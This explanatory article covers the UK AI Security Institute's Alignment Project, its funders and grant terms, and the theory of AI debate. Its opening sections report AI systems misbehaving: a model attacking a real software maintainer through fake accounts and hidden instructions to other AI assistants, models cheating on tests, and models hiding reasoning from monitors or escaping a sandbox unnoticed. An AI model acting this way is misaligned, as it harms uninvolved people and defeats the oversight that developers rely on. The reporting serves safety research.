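# OpenAI and Microsoft's funding of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

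## Alignment research and the UK AI Security Institute

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million. On 20 February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit in India ended, British ministers announced that OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million to the fund and that Microsoft had also pledged support, but they did not say how much. These and other contributions brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

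### Alignment and control

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. The word also refers to the property itself, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". The limits matter because a system can complete its task and still do things along the way that nobody wanted. Alignment is difficult partly because developers shape a language model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out line by line. They train the model on a vast amount of text, then reward or correct its outputs, and have to test it to find out how it behaves in situations unlike its training.

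A case of misalignment occurred at AISI itself in July 2026, when it was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could carry out cyberattacks. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was normal at AISI then, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

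In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the model submitted a malicious code change to a software project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI says no real-world harm followed.

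The model may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the test, since it called the people it was attacking "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested this explanation in simulation. When a model's record of its work on a long task becomes too long to process at once, software condenses it into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code change and inserted facts indicating that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

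After about four such edits, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. With 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Missing information therefore explains little of the behaviour. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answer and action was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. Järviniemi and colleagues raise the possibility that alignment training carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They leave this open because settling it would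 take detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Less dramatic cases are common. In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described models breaking the rules of cyber tests to get the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the machine running the test. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI takes this to mean that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. If so, better alignment research ought to help. AISI is cautious about how quickly, because developers had still not trained the behaviour away more than a year after researchers reported it.

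AI control, by contrast, covers measures meant to prevent harm even if an AI system is misaligned. AISI first responded to its incident with such measures. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. AISI wrote in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. These measures restricted and monitored what models could do during tests, without changing Mythos 5 or any other model.

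A test environment is fairly easy to lock down, but an AI agent doing ordinary work often needs the internet and real files to be useful, so much of the control over it relies on monitoring. Typically, one AI model reviews another's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning text a model writes while working through a task, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

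### The state of alignment in late 2026

Alignment was still unsolved in December 2026, and the fallback, monitoring models for misbehaviour, was getting weaker. In AISI's technical report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that "Alignment is not solved" and that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The next day, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. He added that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits what AISI saw in Mythos 5, though the cause may have been different. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability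 across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

AISI based its warning partly on tests of how much a model can work out without writing anything down, since a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news account of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models do this unprompted.

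In one experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about one run in six ended in an undetected escape. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, 凤凰网科技 reported, but AISI is worried about the upward trend in undetected escapes.

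Lindsey suggests that if less of a model's reasoning appears in text, monitors can try to read its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This may improve the tools for control, but control is still a way of catching misaligned behaviour. The case for funding work on alignment itself is that a model which behaves as intended produces less misaligned behaviour for monitors to catch.

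### The AI Security Institute

The UK set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology rather than an arm's-length body. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including some who previously held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

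AISI is best known for testing AI models. In the winter of 2023 to 2024 it began testing them before their release, and in late 2024 it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how well a model's safeguards work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI passes its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen those safeguards.

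AISI is not a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on securing their models as voluntary. Its position is slightly awkward, because it relies on the goodwill of companies whose products it criticises, and some of them now also put money into its research fund. In September 2026, seven months after OpenAI's pledge, AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. This is one sign that the money has not silenced AISI, but it does not show whether the researchers whom the fund supports are equally free to criticise the companies.

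AISI started alignment research somewhat later than testing. When Geoffrey Irving joined in April 2024, most of its technical work was testing for dangerous capabilities and testing safeguards. Irving had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, and he became AISI's chief scientist (he has since left). He spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and especially on the risk of people losing control of AI.

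Irving's reasons for moving are relevant to why a government would pay for alignment research. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI. He thought every existing technical approach still had to reach important conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it. He believed most people at the labs meant well but were under constant market pressure to move fast. He also thought safety work done inside a lab tends to speed up AI progress as well as make it safer, a tradeoff he considered often worthwhile but felt uneasy about.

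This suggests that researchers outside the labs will do some work that a company under commercial pressure would put off, though it does not show that their research will go any faster. AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control in March 2025, and published a wider research agenda in May. It has its own alignment team, and the Alignment Project, launched that July, funds people elsewhere to work on the same problem.

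### Who paid for outside research before the fund

Researchers outside the frontier labs had few places to apply for funding. The largest philanthropic call for proposals open to them in early 2025 was probably from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* set out a plan to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The planned $40 million was worth about £30 million at the time, more than the Alignment Project's total funding after the OpenAI and Microsoft pledges.

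The call covered 21 research areas, including control and monitoring as well as alignment. Open Philanthropy worried that many available techniques would fail with sufficiently capable AI, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers completely. It therefore wanted early theoretical work as well as experiments on current models. For applicants whose ideas did not fit, it listed six schemes run by other organisations, including three run by AISI.

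AI companies had also funded outside research. OpenAI ran its Superalignment Fast Grants in 2023 and 2024 for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up an AI Safety Fund. OpenAI and Microsoft's funding in February 2026 was new in that it went to a fund run by a government.

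AISI's earlier grant schemes were small and mostly funded work on topics other than alignment. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 per project for work on making society more resilient to AI, for example where financial markets or energy grids depend on it. AISI chose 20 projects, so it can have spent at most £4 million on them. The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad. It covered misuse and attacks on AI systems alongside other safety questions, according to AISI's *Grants* page.

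The Challenge Fund's terms were rather strict for a small research group. AISI paid monthly in arrears, after the grantee had reported on agreed milestones, and considered advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then typically spent about two weeks improving their full proposal with the help of a Research Sponsor, an AISI expert. The Alignment Project kept the expression of interest and the Research Sponsor.

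## July 2025: the fund, its backers and its terms

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, less than five months after it opened the Challenge Fund. The project offered up to £1 million per grant, five times the Challenge Fund's maximum, for work on both alignment and control. Ministers made an economic case for the fund as well as a safety one, arguing in the UK government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that lack of trust is one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and that solving alignment would remove that barrier.

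The initial £15 million was rounded, and the Government of Canada (2025) gave the total as £15.9 million, or CAN$29 million. This was a fair amount of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million, compared with roughly $20 million for the new fund. But Open Philanthropy had since planned its $40 million call, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research, was already running Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

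### The founding backers

Nine organisations joined AISI at the launch. They included ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also joined, as did the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that runs research programmes for the Canadian government. The two companies were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Anthropic, the only frontier lab among the nine. The other three were Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; Halcyon Futures, a non-profit that helps people start AI safety organisations; and the Safe AI Fund, a venture investor.

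Only two contributions came with a figure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gave CAN$1 million through CIFAR (about £550,000 at the exchange rate implied by the Canadian announcement), and AWS offered up to £5 million in compute credits. Anthropic also promised compute but gave no amount in its post, which LatestLY reproduced in *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources* (2025). The launch announcements contain no figures for the other backers or for the UK government's own share.

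It is also unclear whether the £15 million included the AWS credits. The Government of Canada described the £15.9 million as an investment by a coalition that included AWS, which suggests that the total included them. But CIFAR's notice to researchers, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), listed the credits as something the fund would provide in addition. If the total included all £5 million of credits, the fund had at most about £11 million in cash and investment when it opened.

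Davidson wrote that the Canadian money was specifically for Canadian research. Other funders could also set conditions and issue their own contracts. In this respect the Alignment Project was closer to a shared application process for several funders than to a single fund. OpenAI and Microsoft joined it on those terms in February 2026.

### Grants, compute and investment

Universities and non-profits could apply for a grant, normally of £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders would consider more. The grant could pay for salaries, equipment, software, data and travel. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, it would cover all of a project's eligible costs. For overheads such as rent and administration, applicants could add 20% to the cost of labour. Applicants who wanted more for overheads had to submit their calculations for AISI to review.

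Compute credits were meant to allow experiments that university researchers could not otherwise afford. They are less flexible than cash because they cover running an experiment but not paying the people who design it. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, says that AISI also had a compute budget with providers other than AWS, and that projects could request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety. By August 2026 the fund's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, also mentioned API credits, which cover using an AI company's models over the internet. Anthropic's contribution may have taken this form.

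Companies could also apply, though generally for equity investment rather than grants. The investment strand seems to have been less developed than the others when the fund opened. Schmidt Sciences wrote that the project "will also seek venture capital", and AISI told applicants in August that it would later explain the timing of investment offers.

The Safe AI Fund was the only founding backer whose main business was investing in AI safety start-ups. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had set it up to make first investments of $100,000, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. A forum post addressed to founders, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, advertised a wider range, from $100,000 for the earliest-stage companies up to $1–2 million. The post also named Google DeepMind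 as a collaborator. One of the fund's advisers worked there, but the company was not among the official backers.

UK subsidy law is one reason for treating companies differently. An organisation that sells goods or services in a market could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over the previous three financial years. The standard grant contract of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, also required the funded work to be non-commercial. A start-up that wanted to build and sell a safety product therefore had to find a funder in the coalition that would accept a commercial project. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official grant listing, said such applicants should expect additional terms.

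### How AISI would choose projects

Applicants first had to submit an expression of interest by 10 September. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. This took little work for someone new to the field, and AISI said it wanted people who had never considered alignment before. It planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline, a tight schedule for the more than 800 applications it received.

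AISI assessed proposals on five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

- Relevance: the project had to fit the fund's aims, preferably one of its published research areas, although AISI was open to other ideas.
- Feasibility: the plan needed clear objectives and methods, and had to be realistic for its time and budget.
- Innovation: the work had to go beyond incremental improvements to what already existed.
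- Actionability: the project needed tangible outputs and a plausible route to their use by AI developers, policymakers or other researchers.
- Team: the applicants had to have the expertise and track record to do the work, with a reasonable budget.

Actionability looks hardest for theorists to show, since their results may take years to become useful. AISI said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits. But when an applicant asked which criteria counted most, it answered that the proposals most likely to be shortlisted would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact, while also being technically sound and novel. A mathematician could therefore apply, but needed to explain well how a theorem would eventually make an AI system safer.

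Research Sponsors reviewed the eligible expressions of interest. Each shortlisted team then worked with one sponsor on a full application, due on 15 October. AISI's documents differ on whether teams had three or four weeks for this. The sponsor could comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and would check the final version before submission.

The sponsor's part in the selection ended there. A separate panel would assess the full applications and make recommendations, and a selection board would take the final decisions between 5 and 19 November. AISI kept sponsors off the panel because people who have spent weeks improving a proposal tend to become advocates for it. It also barred them from telling applicants the result. Keeping sponsors off the panel was a sensible but fairly narrow safeguard, because it did not ensure that the panel was independent of AISI or the funders, and the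 panel could only consider proposals that had passed the sponsors' review.

In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* similarly reported that expert reviewers had assessed the full proposals in depth alongside a "moderation board".

According to AISI's *How to apply*, each funder could also review and score proposals by its own criteria. AISI's application documents do not include those criteria, so applicants could not know what a particular funder was looking for, or whether a proposal that satisfied the panel might still fail to attract a funder. At the launch, City AM had questioned in *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* whether the project's heavy reliance on corporate partners left it independent.

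### The advisory board

The fund had seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, later won a grant. Zico Kolter headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sat on OpenAI's board. Andrea Lincoln was a computer scientist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris ran Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control. Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Marcelo Mattar, who taught psychology and neural science at New York University, were experts on the human mind.

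AISI said the board's role was to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. The selection procedure has no step in which the advisers score applications or approve grants, so they presumably influenced the project through the choice of research topics.

Goldwasser and Lincoln both publicly praised approaches that seek provable guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system will behave within certain limits. Lincoln's reason was that a solution to alignment has to withstand optimisation pressure. When developers train a system hard to score well on a measure, it tends to learn ways of scoring well without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A safeguard that works in most tests may fail under that pressure, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions.

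### The grant contract

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a template of its standard contract for the projects it would fund itself. Other funders could use different terms. The template still had an official's margin note about whether to change or add to one clause, so the signed agreements may differ from it in places.

The department would pay grantees monthly in arrears against milestone reports, as in the Challenge Fund, and would make advances only in exceptional cases. Grantees had to submit each claim by the tenth working day of the following month, and the department would pay within 30 days of approving it. AISI expected that most grantees would also have a monthly call with their Research Sponsor.

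The terms gave the department broad power to change or end a grant. After a review, it could raise or lower the grant, redefine the performance measures or require an improvement plan. It could also alter the funded work with reasonable written notice, but the grantee could not. Either side could end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), which the department had shortened from the three months in its usual terms. If a grantee broke the agreement or made too little progress, the department could stop payments and demand repayment of some or all of the money already paid, but it had to give the grantee a chance to fix any problems that could be fixed.

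The contract also required grantees to report any additional funding they sought for the same project, and they could not accept it if the department refused. This could constrain alignment researchers, who often combine support from several funders. AISI had told applicants only that co-funding was allowed and that they must declare it.

Grantees owned the intellectual property they produced, but gave the department a free, permanent and worldwide licence to use it in support of other projects, with the right to sub-license it. The definition of "use" included selling products based on the work. In principle, the department could pass a funded method on to an AI developer without paying the researchers who invented it. For alignment research this is mostly an advantage, because a technique for making models safer does little good unless the companies that train the models can use it. The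 licence would matter more to a team that hoped to make money from its invention.

AISI said that it would settle any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. It expected investors to worry more than the government about commercially sensitive information. The department's own contract does not require researchers to get its approval before publishing their findings. It lets grantees spend the money on publishing and publicising their research, and requires them to acknowledge the department's support. They can also use the money to give evidence to parliamentary committees or offer expert advice on policy, but not to pay for lobbying.

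A researcher might still hesitate over a clause that let the department suspend or end a grant if any employee of the grantee brought the department "into disrepute". The clause did not cover the companies backing the fund, so under this contract a grantee had more reason to be careful about criticising the government than about criticising Anthropic or, later, OpenAI. Other funders' contracts could differ.

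### How long a project could last

AISI's documents gave different project lengths. According to the cost guidance, projects would last "4 to 6 months only", and the department's template contract has room for six monthly payments. The application page gave a range of 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default. AISI explained the difference in its clarification document. It recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general, and added that the shorter period was not a strict limit.

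The government's financial year probably explains the difference. It ends on 31 March, a little over four months after the planned funding decisions, and the contract required grantees to return, if asked, any advance they had not spent or committed by then. AISI was willing to let a project start later if it needed to fall in the next financial year.

The terms could vary by funder. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR gave four Canadian projects CAN$165,000 each for one year, with a possible extension for a second. Each grant was worth about £90,000, near the bottom of the fund's range. The first year would cost CAN$660,000, so the Canadian pledge of CAN$1 million could not on its own pay for a second year for all four.

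### What the terms meant for researchers

A university could manage with payment in arrears because it has other income to pay salaries in the meantime. Hiring was a bigger problem, because AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement and a university may need months to recruit a postdoctoral researcher. AISI told applicants who raised this that they could include recruitment in their timeline, but a project of only four to six months was still much easier to staff with existing employees. The grant could pay a PhD student for work on the project but not for a whole four-year doctorate, and a student could lead an application only if the university also employed them.

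The department would not negotiate its contract with universities. AISI's documents were inconsistent about how long grantees had to sign it, giving both one week and two weeks. The agreement was with the university rather than the researcher, so it would end if the lead researcher took a job elsewhere.

AISI said that teams of one or two people could apply and that it had no preference for larger ones. But a lead applicant needed an employment contract with an eligible organisation for the whole length of the grant, which independent researchers would not have. AISI offered to match them with a host organisation that would receive and manage the money, but only case by case. They could instead set up their own organisation, but the grant would not pay to register it, and they would probably have to give up equity if it was a company.

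The payment terms would also have been hardest on a small organisation without a host. Suppose its project cost £15,000 a month and began on 1 January. If it claimed for January at the mid-February deadline, and the department approved the claim at once but took the full 30 days to pay, the first money would arrive in mid-March. By then the team would have spent £30,000 on January and February. Two people with savings or another grant could manage this, but a team without either would have needed the advance payment that AISI reserved for exceptional cases.

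## August 2025: the research questions the fund put to applicants

To attract newcomers to alignment, AISI had to explain its open problems. It published a research agenda on the fund's website and, on 1 August 2025, in a series of forum posts. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions. The first, which AISI called AI control, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that put collective security at risk, even when the systems may attempt them. The second, which it called AI alignment, is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. A project could address either question.

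AISI arranged the agenda by academic discipline so that a mathematician or a psychologist could easily find the relevant part. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) listed eleven areas. Five were branches of theory: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The others were guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward), cognitive science, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), benchmark design, methods for shaping a model after its initial training, and AI control. For AI control, AISI invited practical work on restricting what AI systems can do and on using other models to oversee them.

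### Why AISI chose these fields

In its opening post, The Alignment Project said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. AISI's alignment team had explained why in May 2025. It said researchers find it hard to tell which alignment problems most need solving, because the value of one piece of work depends on what others are doing. They therefore tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much.

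The team's remedy was to sketch a complete argument that some AI system is safe, look for the gaps in it, and turn each gap into a problem that specialists in an existing discipline would recognise. It could then fund those specialists without first teaching them the whole field of AI alignment. The team thought there were already enough such problems for ten times as many theorists. Irving advertised the fund on a discussion forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the post, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) wrote that a core theme was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory.

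Irving gave a further reason in a talk that October, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He said that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a newcomer had a fair chance of finding one that everyone else had missed. He pointed to public-key cryptography, where a small number of ideas made a seemingly hopeless problem manageable. The example shows that this can happen, but alignment may be a different kind of problem.

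The topics also reflected AISI's own interests. Many of the alignment questions concern debate, a method Irving helped invent. AISI acknowledged the imbalance and told applicants not to read it as a judgement of importance, because its staff had written most about what they knew best.

### How debate works

Rewarding a model for good outputs stops working when people cannot tell a good output from a bad one, as may happen with a very long program or an unfamiliar research plan. Scalable oversight aims to solve this problem, and debate is one of the main proposals.

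Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debates.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess only this small point about passports, rather than compare Alaska and Bali in full. If both debaters always choose their best argument, the outcome of this one line of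 argument is evidence about the whole comparison.

The saving is easier to measure when the debate is about a computation. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation that takes 1,048,576 steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice first states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point, after 524,288 steps. If Bob disputes this, the error must be in the first half. If he accepts it, the error must be in the second half, because they agree on what the memory contained at the start of that half but not on the result at its end. Each exchange halves the number of steps in dispute, so 1,024 remain after ten exchanges and only one remains after 20. The judge checks that step to find out who was wrong.

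Doubling the length of the computation would add one exchange. The method requires the computation to be deterministic, meaning the same state always leads to the same next state. Otherwise the debaters could honestly disagree about what happened at the midpoint.

### The 2018 result

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its cube. Computer scientists roughly equate this with being practical. For a question 100 characters long, the cube is a million steps, whereas an exponential algorithm might take 2^100, or about 10^30.

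PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a judge, running in polynomial time, for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Optimal play means that both debaters always make the best available move.

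The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be restated as a question about a game. The question is whether Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each reply Bob might make, so that the judge always ends up accepting her case. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer to the original problem is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. The judge needs to see only the moves that the debaters actually make.

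For comparison, a polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only polynomial-time problems. If a single AI system supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can solve problems in NP, whose correct solutions are quick to check. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. So in principle, adding a second AI system to attack the first one's answer greatly extends what a limited judge can supervise.

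Irving and colleagues presented this as an analogy, since a human judge is not an algorithm and can be prejudiced or confused. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the experimenters had decided in advance which of them would be honest. The result therefore shows that truth can have an advantage when opponents select the evidence, but not that training makes a system honest.

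### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving example, Bob has to know the correct state at every midpoint, which may mean running the whole computation himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. This gives up much of the appeal of debate, which is that most of the argument can go unstated.

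If the debaters keep dividing the argument instead, a dishonest one can exploit the honest one's limits with an obfuscated argument, in which both know there is a flaw but neither can find it in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers (apart from 1) into ten ranges and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number, and the widely used RSA encryption system relies on how difficult that is.

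Bob can only guess which range contains the flaw. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and Bob guesses again. If one claim in ten is false at each stage, Bob finds the flaw after five rounds in about one debate in 100,000. Alice wins nearly all the others, and training rewards her for winning.

Researchers saw the problem in practice before anyone had a theory of it. According to AISI's *Cognitive Science*, OpenAI's studies with human debaters showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. This suggests that AI systems would also learn these tactics if they worked.

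### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the game so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

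In every round but the last, the protocol compares Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability that his new estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares his probability with the human judgement. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she got it wrong. She also earns an initial reward based on how well her answer to the main question agrees with Bob's first estimate.

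Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too low. If a person judged that subclaim straight away, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she would gain nothing. Bob is therefore not penalised for admitting that he does not know where the flaw is, as long as Alice does not know either.

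An honest Alice has an advantage because she knows which subclaims are true. If Bob gives false probabilities, he must eventually either contradict his earlier estimates or disagree with the human judge. The rewards grow each round, so Alice's gain when this happens outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each side. Both guarantees depend on d, the number of rounds, and ρ (rho), which measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts. On nearly all questions, an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the proportion of questions the prover answers correctly and η (eta) is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. If η is negligible, that estimator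 limits a prover that is right 70% of the time to at most 70% of the average payoff guaranteed to an honest prover. A developer could therefore use the prover's average payoff to check whether training had worked.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proven bound on how much more grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. Alice must therefore keep the number of subclaims small. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one uses the true answers, which nobody would have during real training. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asked applicants to prove that this obstacle is unavoidable or find a way round it, and to look for natural assumptions that would permit a polynomial-time method. Such a method would give developers better reason to think ordinary training could produce a good estimator.

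### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest prover can rely on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ times ε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies show to be effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be right is far less stable. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of error, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one step is always wrong. The conclusion would then always fail, so ρ is 100.

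Developers need roughly ρ^d debates in training to get a useful signal, ignoring constant factors. With five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates for the drug question and 10 billion for the proof.

If every manageable way of breaking down a problem is unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's argument, even a correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. As a result, the protocol cannot settle some questions even though both debaters know the answer. The researchers suggest that debaters might one day prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

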